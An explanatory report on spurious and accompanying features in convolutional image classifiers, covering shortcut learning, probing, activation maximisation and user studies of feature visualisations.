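# Accompanying and spurious features in deep convolutional networks

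## What is an accompanying feature, and when is it spurious?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, common in image recognition, that learns to label pictures from examples that people have labelled. During training, it picks up visual properties that help predict the label. Some of these are part of the labelled object, while others only tend to appear beside it, as an arm often does in photographs of dumbbells. Researchers call the arm an accompanying feature. They study such features because a network that relies on them can do well on familiar photographs and badly on unfamiliar ones, and because the usual measure of quality, accuracy on a set of test images, often doesn't reveal the problem.

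### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional layer slides a set of filters, which are small tables of weights, over that grid. At every position the layer multiplies each filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and, in most networks, sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces one channel, a map of numbers called activations, which are high where the local pattern resembles the filter. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps, and pooling steps between layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest or the average value in each neighbourhood. An activation in an early layer therefore depends on a few pixels and may track an edge or a patch of colour, while one in a late layer depends on much of the picture and may track something like a wheel or a face.

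A *unit* is one channel or one neuron of the network, and a layer's *representation* of an image is the list of activations that the image produces there. The network computes the score for class i as a weighted sum, sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼrⱼ + bᵢ, where rⱼ is the activation of unit j in the next-to-last layer, wᵢⱼ is that unit's weight for the class, and bᵢ is a constant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048 units in this layer. The output unit that holds sᵢ is the *class unit* for label i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Because the sum is linear, each unit's contribution to a class can be calculated separately. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, multiply the unit's average activation on images that the network assigns to the class by the unit's weight for that class.

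Training adjusts all these weights in small steps that reduce the error on the labelled images. The procedure doesn't specify which properties of an image the network should rely on.

To find out what a representation contains, researchers often train a *linear probe*. They freeze the network, record the activations h at one layer for many images, and fit a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict some property of the image from h. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers because they measure a network without changing it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the paper's probes for the class label had an error of 99% on the raw pixels and 31% at the last block of ResNet-50. No layer can add information about the image that the pixels lacked, but deeper layers increasingly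 put that information in a form that a simple weighted sum can pick out.

A layer *encodes* a feature if one can read the feature off its activations. When a probe fails to find a feature, the layer may still encode it, because the probe may have been too simple (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A probe can also succeed without reflecting anything the network has learned. In an untrained network with random weights, Alain and Bengio saw the probes' error on handwritten digits fall from 8% to 2%.

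### Core, accompanying and spurious features

Singla and Feizi define *core* features as visual features that are always part of the object's definition. They call a feature spurious if it is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in photographs labelled "band aid". This report uses "spurious" more narrowly. An *accompanying* feature is any property that tends to occur with the labelled thing in the data but is not part of it. It is *spurious* if its link to the label can break outside the training data, so that relying on it causes errors.

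An example from *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) shows why the distinction matters. Bright nights coincide with large tides because the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call the correlation spurious, since neither causes the other, but it is stable, and someone might predict the tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night.

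Grass behind a cow is the textbook case. It is an accompanying feature because it is not part of the cow, and it is spurious because the link breaks when a cow is on a beach. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs. The tagger gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in an Alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among the top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea.

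Three photographs illustrate a worry without measuring it, but the same paper also reports an experiment on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. A convolutional network misclassified 19% of pictures from camera sites in its training data and 41% of pictures from new sites. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the background, because new sites differ in lighting and camera angle as well as in vegetation. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, errors fell to 8% at the familiar sites and 20% at the new ones, so a gap remained.

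Which features are core depends on the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of classifying birds as waterbirds or landbirds. The water in the background is irrelevant if the label is meant to describe the bird itself, but if the label is meant to describe habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's appearance is a distraction. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, from those created by how the pictures were collected, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on waterbird pictures.

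A core feature is part of the object itself, but it may not be enough to identify the object. Wheels are a core feature of a car, even in a photograph that hides them. But a network can't safely rely on wheels alone to recognize cars, because buses and bicycles also have wheels and a car up on bricks has none. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that make this mistake by treating one real attribute of an object as its whole definition.

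Rosy cheeks on a face labelled "wearing lipstick" are a harder case. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, trained a convolutional network to recognise 40 attributes of faces in celebrity photographs. In two of the photographs they masked the mouth or replaced it with a different one, and the lipstick score hardly changed. Something other than the lips kept the score up, possibly cheek colour. Cheeks are not lips, so their colour is at most an accompanying feature. But people who wear lipstick often wear blusher too, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it is problematic to mark the two attributes either as related or as unrelated. Their method compares the relations between attributes inside the network with a list of relations that people draw up, and they advise leaving a pair off the list when neither answer is trustworthy.

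The definitions narrow this disagreement but do not end it. Whether rosy cheeks are spurious depends on the pictures the network is used on, since their link to lipstick may hold well enough at film premieres but will not on a ski slope. The answer also depends on the standard applied. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few relied on the statistician's causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, did not generalise to new data, would not be used by a human, or was socially harmful. A lipstick detector that relies on rosy cheeks uses a cue that a person probably would not, but it might generalise perfectly well.

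### Four claims that need separate evidence

Saying that a network "has learned the grass" can mean that grass correlates with the label in the data, that the network encodes grass, that it uses grass, or that this use does harm. Correlation is a property of the dataset, and one can establish it by counting, without a network. Testing whether the network encodes grass requires a probe. A network uses a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output, so evidence of use has to come from altering images or activations. Harm appears as errors on images where grass no longer goes with the label.

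Each claim can hold without the next. Suppose every horse picture in a dataset carries a photographer's tag in one corner, and shrinking the pictures to the network's input size blurs the tag away completely. The tag correlates perfectly with horses in the dataset, but no layer can encode it because the shrunken pictures no longer contain it.

Now suppose the tag stays legible. A probe may read it from some layer even though later layers give it no influence on the "horse" score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such features as leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never accesses. A layer can even encode a feature that has no correlation with the label. In an experiment in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), a convolutional network learned to name the garment in pictures of clothing, each given one of ten colours at random. A linear probe could read the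 colour from the intermediate activations, although colour did not help with the task.

This does not happen with every feature. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed ImageNet photographs with different JPEG settings, which leave faint traces in the pixels. When the settings had no relation to the class, a probe on the trained network identified them with close to chance accuracy. So finding a feature in a layer is weak evidence that the network relies on it, and how weak depends on the feature.

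In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a source tag on about a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark. They compared a deep neural network with an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both models learned from the same pictures and recognised horses with high accuracy, but only the Fisher-vector model used the correlation between the tag and horses. Cutting out the tag markedly weakened that model's "horse" decision and left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari switched the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

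But the network also had a weakness. Software had padded the pictures at the edges to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output for aeroplanes.

In the remaining case, a network uses an accompanying feature without harm, as the JPEG experiment shows. Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how often its training pictures had that setting. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding training pictures with similar representations. As the link between class and setting grew stronger, reliance on compression traces raised accuracy on test pictures that they had recompressed by the same rule. On the original test pictures, accuracy held steady while the link was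 weak, but the same reliance lowered it once the link was strong.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to tell which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to combine this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. It worked for the hospitals in its data but did surprisingly poorly at new ones.

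### Why test accuracy cannot settle the matter

Developers normally set aside a random part of their labelled images before training and measure accuracy on that part. This can reveal that a network has only memorised its training images, but not that it relies on an accompanying feature, because a random split preserves the feature's correlation with the label in the test set.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cow and camel pictures, with grass in 95% of the cow pictures and sand in the rest, and the reverse for camels. A classifier that uses only the background will score 95% on a test set with the same proportions. It gets every cow on sand and every camel on grass wrong, but these make up only 5% of the pictures. If the correlation were perfect, classifying by background and classifying by animal would give the same answer on every test picture, and collecting more pictures from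 the same source would never distinguish the two rules.

Geirhos and colleagues made a toy dataset in which stars appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A small fully connected network, which has separate weights for every position, did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. A convolutional network slides the same filters across the whole picture, and this design would have kept it from learning the position rule. But for any classifier, high accuracy on pictures like the training ones doesn't show which feature it uses.

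The lipstick network is a less artificial case. Its error on "wearing lipstick" was 8.1%, lower than its average of 11.1% over all attributes, but lipstick was among the four attributes whose internal relations differed most from the list that Zhang and colleagues drew up. That ranking is only as reliable as the list, but accuracy alone would have made lipstick look like a success.

Geirhos and colleagues call a decision rule a *shortcut* if it performs well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Strictly, a "spurious feature" is the property that such a rule depends on, but writers use both terms loosely. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field still has no agreed formal definition.

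Lapuschkin and colleagues use an older name for the same behaviour, which comes from Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to answer sums by tapping a hoof in the early 1900s. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that 89% of the horse's answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it wore blinders. This was because Hans stopped tapping when he saw a tiny jerk of the head that questioners made without knowing it. When Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

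## What do images synthesised from a network's units show?

Accuracy on test photographs doesn't show which features a network relies on, so researchers have looked for ways to inspect the network itself. In one of the older methods, activation maximisation, they pick a unit and search for a picture that makes it respond strongly. If a class unit has come to respond to something that accompanies the object, that thing should appear in the picture.

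### From noise to a picture

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, lay out the steps. The search begins with an image x of random pixel values. The network processes it and gives the activation a(x) of the chosen unit. Backpropagation, the calculation that training also uses to adjust weights, then yields the gradient ∂a/∂x. For every colour value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value went up slightly. Every value then moves a small step in the direction that raises the activation,

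x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size, and the cycle repeats until the picture settles. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Images synthesised for first-layer units are easy to check, because that layer's filters can be displayed directly as small patches of colour. Qin and colleagues got almost the same patterns from synthesis as from displaying the filters. Deeper layers can't be checked this way. The search there can also end at many different images, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes that gradient steps can at best reach a local maximum. No small change improves an image at a local maximum, but a very different image might activate the unit more strongly.

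For a class unit, Qin and colleagues recommend maximising the raw score rather than the softmax probability, because the search could raise the probability just by lowering the scores of other classes. The resulting picture can contain anything that raises the class's score, including features that several classes share.

In exactly this form, the search tends to produce an unrecognisable image for a class unit. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) attribute this to the number of possible images. Their images are 227 pixels square, with about 155,000 colour values, and very few combinations of those values resemble a photograph. Some shapeless images still excite a unit strongly, and nothing in the objective steers the search away from them.

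The remedy is a prior, meaning a rule or penalty that favours natural-looking images. The search then maximises a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for unnatural images. One common choice of R is total variation, the summed difference between neighbouring pixels, which is high for static and low for smooth surfaces with a few sharp edges. Another method shifts the image by a few pixels between steps, so that a pattern has to activate the unit in more than one position. *SALVE* (2025) still uses such hand-made priors, combining total variation with a penalty on large pixel values and with random shifts, rotations and crops. It applies the search to features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active features out of many.

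### Dumbbells with arms

The best-known result comes from *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and synthesised images for a range of classes, using a prior that made neighbouring pixels correlate as they do in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but always with a muscular arm attached. *Inceptionism* suggested that the network had perhaps never been trained on an image of a dumbbell that nobody was holding.

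The pictures are persuasive because a prior about neighbouring pixels would not produce an arm. The arm must have come from the network's weights, so drawing it raised the dumbbell score. That is some evidence that the network uses arms to recognise dumbbells, but the post shows four pictures for this class and no measurements. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not count the training photographs with an arm in them, so the correlation in the data remained a guess. They also did not give the score for a dumbbell lying on the floor, so the post doesn't show how much the arm mattered or whether it led to mistakes.

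### Searching a generator's codes

Pictures made with hand-made priors are hard to read. In one of the examples that Qin and colleagues reproduce, the image for "lipstick" contains three vague lipsticks. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the hand-made prior with a learned one, an image generator, and searched for a good input to the generator instead of adjusting pixels. Their objective is

ŷ = arg max over y of [ Φₕ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ].

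Here Φ is the network under study, h is the chosen unit, and Φₕ is that unit's activation on an image. G is the generator, a second network that turns a code y, a list of numbers, into an image G(y). ‖y‖ is the size of the code, and λ sets how heavily size counts against activation; 0.005 worked best. The search returns ŷ, the code that maximises the bracket, and G(ŷ) is the synthesised image.

The generator had already been trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from their activations at a late layer of CaffeNet, an eight-layer convolutional network. It was trained to produce images that matched the original's pixels, produced similar activations, and could not be distinguished from real photographs by another network. During the search, the gradient passes from unit h back through the image and the generator to the code, while the weights of the generator and the network containing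 h stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues limited each number in the code to a range typical of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

They chose the remaining settings by eye, keeping those that gave the best images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the unit and how recognisable it was.

Several of the pictures contain more than the labelled object. The lawn mower stands on grass, and the image for "cell phone" includes a human hand. Qin and colleagues conclude from the second image that the network had learned to detect both the phone and the hand.

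The method also works on units inside a network, which have no labels to indicate what they respond to. Nguyen and colleagues examined a network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of place. Other researchers had already studied its units by sliding a patch across real photographs and recording which regions, when covered, made the activation drop. For one unit in the fifth layer, these regions were television screens. The synthesised images suggested that the unit also responds to the people on the screen.

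The "swimming trunks" unit shows how an association can change during training. Nguyen and colleagues saved a copy of CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps and synthesised images from each copy. Early images for this unit showed people against blue ocean, but they changed gradually, and by about 300,000 steps they showed the garment. The generator stayed the same, so the change must have come from the network. However, this evidence comes from a single unit, judged by watching a video. The blue water may also have kept some influence on the unit's score after it faded from the images, because a search for the strongest response can miss a feature that adds only a little.

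### What photographs leave open

Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons to synthesise images rather than only search a large collection for the photographs that activate a unit most, which would be simpler. The search requires photographs like the training data, which may not be available. Even a large collection may lack the most informative picture. Photographs also show objects with their surroundings, so if a unit responds to a lawn mower on grass, we cannot tell whether the grass contributes to the response. If synthesis starts from an image without grass and produces one with grass, they argue, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass.

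The generator was also trained on ImageNet photographs, so it may draw grass under a mower because mowers stood on grass in its own training data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks on altered pictures to test how far the synthesised images depend on the network. Google's dumbbell images are uglier but less open to this objection, because their prior contained no information about which things appear together.

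In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) quantified the comparison with photographs, although for vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. They studied sparse-autoencoder features, some of which fire on nearly the same photographs but represent different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They started from a photograph rather than noise, turned one feature up or down inside the network, and had a decoder redraw the image. A language model was then given various kinds of evidence about a feature and had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

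On a dataset of North American birds, with one of the two transformers, the language model was right 66.3% of the time when it saw only the top-activating photographs. Adding the redrawn images raised this to 68.2%. Adding photographs with low activation instead raised it to 73.0%, and using all three together gave 74.8%. On ImageNet, with the same transformer, adding redrawn images to the top photographs lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Synthesis seems to supply something that top photographs lack, at least for fine distinctions between birds. But photographs in which the feature is weak or missing helped more, and they take almost no effort to find.

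### Units that respond to several kinds of image

A search that returns one picture per unit can also mislead by blending the different things the unit responds to. The class unit for "grocery store", for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shopfront seen from the car park, and a single search may produce an image with fragments of each in different corners. Repeating the search from fresh noise helps little, because Erhan and colleagues found that different starts usually led to the same final image.

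Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, choose the starting points more carefully. They take the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and record each one's 4,096 activations in the last hidden layer. They compress these to 50 numbers and then to two, which places each photograph on a map where similar photographs lie close together. An algorithm divides the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they average the 15 photographs nearest its centre into one blurry image and start activation maximisation from it. The ten resulting pictures are the unit's *facets*.

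For "bow tie", the facets include a tie on a white background, one person wearing a tie, two people wearing ties, and cats wearing ties. For "fishing reel", they include reels against plain backgrounds, reels beside a fish on grass, and people fishing at sea. The tie on a white background suggests that a person isn't necessary for a high "bow tie" score, and that the wearer is one of several contexts that accompany one. If the search had returned only the person in a bow tie, one might have concluded that the person was necessary. Nobody ran this analysis on Google's dumbbells, so they may also have had a facet without arms that the search didn't find.

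In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues started the search for "fishing reel" from a photograph of a fish on grass. The search added more fish but no reels. Although fish are not part of a reel, adding them was evidently the easiest way to raise the reel score from that starting point.

The starting images also weaken the evidence. A blurry average of photographs of people fishing is already blue where the water would be, and Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this colour layout is part of why their pictures look better than earlier ones. Water in a facet may therefore be left over from the average and have little to do with what activates the unit. But the starting image doesn't always determine the result, since for some hidden units, starting images as different as a white photocopier and a truck converged on the same yellow dog. Nguyen and colleagues also set the number of facets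 by hand, so ten pictures don't mean that a unit has ten facets.

Hidden units can be harder to interpret than class units. The image synthesised for one unit in CaffeNet's sixth layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 photographs that activated the unit most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may detect "something underwater". Alternatively, their clusters may have mixed kinds of picture that should be separate. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question. If the first explanation is right, this unit mainly detects the water that accompanies turtles in the data.

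### Concept vectors, and searching with words

The same search works for any direction in a layer's activations. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used it on concept vectors, which they obtained by fitting linear probes to a late layer of ResNet-50. For each of 148 objects, they trained a probe to separate 50 photographs with the object from 50 without it. The synthesised images for these vectors showed boats with water, cars with stretches of road, and horses with grass or hay.

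Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then checked numerically whether the probe was relying on the objects' surroundings. For each object, they collected photographs that the probe had wrongly identified as containing it, and trained a second probe to detect those photographs. Although the second probe was trained without any photographs of the object, it recognised the object with 74% accuracy on average, against 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' vectors also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they subtracted from the "car" vector the part it shared with the second probe's vector, the road and vegetation became much fainter in the synthesised image.

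All this is evidence that ResNet-50 encodes roads, but not that its own car classes use them. Probes of the same layer that were trained using outlines of the object produced images with less road and water.

Other recent work returns to class units with stronger image generators. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, directly edit the code of a generation model instead of searching step by step for each image. They do this both for network units and for regions of the human visual cortex. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, search over words. Their system fills the blanks in a phrase such as "a picture of a …", Stable Diffusion draws the picture, the classifier scores it, and the gradient runs back to the choice of words. This produces a realistic picture and a description of it.

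One test synthesised pictures for the five units that matter most for the dog sled class in a robust variant of ResNet-50. Human annotators had earlier judged all five units spurious, and none of the pictures centred on a sled. Another test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. The search for the "waterbird" class returned the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor", and the search for "landbird" returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard". None of these words names a bird. The words alone don't prove that scenery is enough for the classifier, because an image generator may well add a duck to a lake even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

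They also gave Stable Diffusion only the class name and counted how many of 100 pictures activated the class. The average was 86 for 15 classes whose leading features annotators had judged core, and 43 for 15 classes with spurious leading features. Optimised phrases raised the second average to 63. The gap may be because pictures of the object alone lacked the context the classifier relied on. But the second group includes "space bar" and "horizontal bar", which an image generator may draw badly, and results varied greatly from class to class.

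*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same group, uses only the network's output probabilities. A language model proposes a phrase, an image generator draws it, the classifier returns a probability, and the language model revises the phrase according to whether the probability rose or fell. The system also tests promising words one at a time, each with its own image. For a standard ResNet-50, water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" with little contribution from the snorkel itself, and background vegetation contributed more to "daisy" than the flower did.

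The daisy result is awkward because daisy is one of the 15 classes whose leading features the annotators had judged core. They looked at the robust ResNet-50, not the standard one, and the two networks may differ. Or one of the methods may give the wrong result for daisies, but a handful of example pictures isn't enough to tell which.

Searching with words has its own limitation, which is that some visual features are hard to describe. ImageNet's photographs of howler monkeys, for example, often have dense foliage with subtle textures behind the animal. For that class, changing the wording hardly affected the probability, and the search did not converge.

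## Do the synthesised images reflect the network or the method?

An arm beside a dumbbell or grass under a lawn mower is evidence about a network only if it comes from the network. A strong image prior could have added the arm or grass instead, even if the unit doesn't respond to it.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places the methods on a scale from a search with no prior to a search through real photographs, which will show grass whenever the dataset does. Hand-made priors lie in between, and learned image generators sit close to the photographs. Pictures become more realistic towards the photographic end, but the risk of misleading correlations also grows. Olah and colleagues warn that with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained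 Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) goes further and calls it impossible to separate the two.

Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, uses a much weaker prior. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strength of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and searches only over the positions. The fixed strengths determine how much fine detail the picture has, but they contain no information about which objects go together, so they can't favour an arm. They may, however, hide an accompanying feature. Fel and colleagues concede that revealing some features, including spurious ones, may require an image whose wave strengths are unlike a natural photograph's.

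Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, rely more on photographs. They look for an image whose activations, in several layers, are distributed like those of real photographs of the class. If most of those photographs contain grass, the search will tend to add grass even if it has no effect on the class score. Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for hidden units. A unit that detects part of an animal's face, for example, is often active when grass is present, because animals are usually outdoors. To correct for this, they weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit under study. This removes irrelevant background only as far as the estimate is accurate.

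### Scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs

Nguyen and colleagues kept their generator fixed, changed what the network learned, and checked whether the synthesised images changed too. If the generator alone determined how the images looked, they would have stayed the same.

They trained three networks of CaffeNet's design, each on 2,000 classes. The first thousand were the ordinary ImageNet classes, and the second thousand were the same classes with every photograph modified. For the first network, they cut each photograph into quarters and shuffled them. For the second, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green. For the third, they blurred the photographs. The first network thus had one class unit for ordinary bramblings, a kind of finch, and another for scrambled bramblings.

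The images for the ordinary classes often had coherent shapes, realistic colours and sharp detail. Those for the modified classes showed cut-up objects, shifted colours or washed-out textures, depending on the network. For each network, the same generator produced both sets, so the difference must come from what the class units had learned. The generator had learned to reproduce unmodified photographs, so its training worked against producing a cut-up bird. Nguyen and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no measurements, but the effect they describe is large and appeared with all three modifications.

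The result is less informative about arms and grass. Every photograph in a modified class had the modification, and nothing else distinguished the class from its ordinary twin, so the network could not have done the task without detecting the modification. In effect the label meant "scrambled brambling", which makes the scrambling a core feature. By contrast, a network could tell dumbbells from the other 999 classes without detecting an arm. The test shows that the generator's output changes when the class score depends strongly on something the generator would not normally produce, but the generator may still determine whether a detail appears when the score hardly depends on it.

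### Classes split by pose

A flaw in some of the images prompted the second test. Some class units produced a *canonical* image, which shows the whole object in a typical view, such as a single table lamp in the centre of the picture. Others produced a school bus cut off at the side, or patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs. The method could have caused this, or the units could have learned from photographs that rarely showed the whole object.

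Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with non-canonical images: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest, an African antelope. They moved the canonical images from each into a new class and left the rest in the original. They then added altered copies to bring each of these ten classes up to about 1,300 images, the usual size, and trained a network on the ten and the 995 untouched classes, 1,005 in all.

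The units for the canonical classes now gave canonical images. The school bus had its wheels and windows, the terrier stood on its feet, and the tabby stood facing the viewer. The units for the remaining photographs gave images much like the earlier, non-canonical ones. So the method can produce an image of a whole bus if the unit has been trained on whole buses.

Few photographs in the original classes were canonical: 2% of the school buses, 3% of the tabby cats, 4% of the Irish terriers, 6% of the hartebeests and 18% of the cups. Nguyen and colleagues also counted canonical photographs in five classes that they had not split and whose synthesised images often showed the whole object. The shares were 49% for brambling, 39% for beacon, 31% for table lamp, 29% for lipstick and 19% for joystick. They conclude that a non-canonical image usually means the unit has learned from varied photographs.

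The percentages fit that explanation, but not perfectly. Cups and joysticks have almost the same share of canonical photographs, yet they fall on opposite sides, so something besides the share must matter. The new school bus class also contained only about 26 original photographs, two per cent of 1,300, and the rest were altered copies of those. A network could easily learn the particular buses in so few pictures.

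What is common in the training photographs affects what appears in the synthesised image. This matters for accompanying features because, if most dumbbell photographs include an arm, one would expect the synthesised image to include one too. But pose is a property of the object itself, and neither test varied an accompanying object.

A direct test would train one network on dumbbells with arms and another on dumbbells without, then synthesise images from both with the same generator. If arms appeared only in the first network's images, they must have come from that network's weights. If they appeared in both sets, the generator would be the likely source.

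### Other signs of the generator's influence

Grass could also get into a synthesised image by being copied from a memorised photograph. Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of synthesised images and searched for the closest training photograph of the same class to each one, comparing first the pixels and then the activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They found no evidence of copying.

Other results in the same paper show that the method does affect the images. The generator gave its best images for CaffeNet, the network whose activations it had learned from, and worse ones for two other ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because the two networks differ in design from CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. For some hidden units that respond to animal faces, the generator also gave poorer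 images than an older method with hand-designed priors. A feature may therefore be missing from an image because the generator draws it badly.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a network on only a tenth of ImageNet. It classified its training photographs perfectly but got only 20.2% of new ones right, compared with 57.4% for a well-trained network. Its synthesised images were worse but still recognisable. They see this as a strength of the method because it shows that the generator also works on poorly trained networks. But it also means that a recognisable synthesised image of a lawn mower does not guarantee that the network can recognise lawn mowers.

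### Can people predict a unit's response from its images?

Even an image that reflects the network faithfully is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Olah and colleagues wrote that synthesis "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." If that is right, people who have seen a unit's synthesised images should predict its responses to new pictures better than people who have seen only photographs.

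Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with hidden units of Inception V1 (GoogLeNet). They showed people reference images for a unit, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. The participants then decided which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the references were images synthesised by Olah and colleagues' method, and 92% when they were real photographs. Guessing would give 50%. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than others.

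However, the test doesn't separate causes from correlates. Suppose a unit responds to lawn mowers, and every photograph that activates it strongly also contains grass. Someone who thinks it responds to grass will still pick the right photograph. People shown real photographs can therefore do well in this test without learning which part of the picture matters.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a harder task to close this gap. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. For a photograph of a mower on grass, they would have to know whether covering the mower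 or the grass lowers the activation more.

Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. Those who saw nine synthesised images were right 67% of the time, the same as those who saw nine photographs or a mixture of the two. People who saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch scored 66%, and those who saw no reference images still scored 60%. Two of the researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, scored only slightly higher, with 69% for synthesised images and 73% for photographs.

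People were right 60% of the time without knowing anything about the unit. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time. Synthesised images raised people's accuracy to 67%, and photographs helped just as much. On this evidence, synthesised images help people a little, but they do not help them separate causes from correlates any better than photographs do.

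This may not fully apply to dumbbells and lawn mowers. The task used hidden units rather than class units, and Olah and colleagues' images, which rely on a hand-made prior rather than a generator. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered. A low score also doesn't prove that an image is wrong, because people may be unable to read it.

Fel and colleagues repeated the task with 174 participants, using class units of two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than people who saw images made by Olah and colleagues' method. The second group did not differ significantly from people who saw no images. So the choice of prior affects how much people learn about the same network. The study had no condition with real photographs, so it is unknown whether MACO images would have helped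 people more than photographs.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people easier questions, such as how well an image matches a class name, or what word describes the image. Their images did better than those of earlier methods, including MACO. These questions measure whether people can recognise the class, so an image of a dumbbell with an arm would score well whether or not the arm affected the network.

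### A 2026 criticism of choosing between two images

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) argue that tests in which people choose between two photographs overstate how well those people understand a unit. Participants see images that activate the unit strongly and images that barely activate it, so they can answer by elimination. If one of the new photographs resembles the weakly activating images, the other must be right.

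To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These contain almost no information about the unit, so people should have had to guess. They were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Because the inflation differs between networks, it undermines comparisons between them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) had reported a slightly higher score for the ResNet than for the transformer, 83% against 80%. The transformer scores higher when each network is measured from its own baseline.

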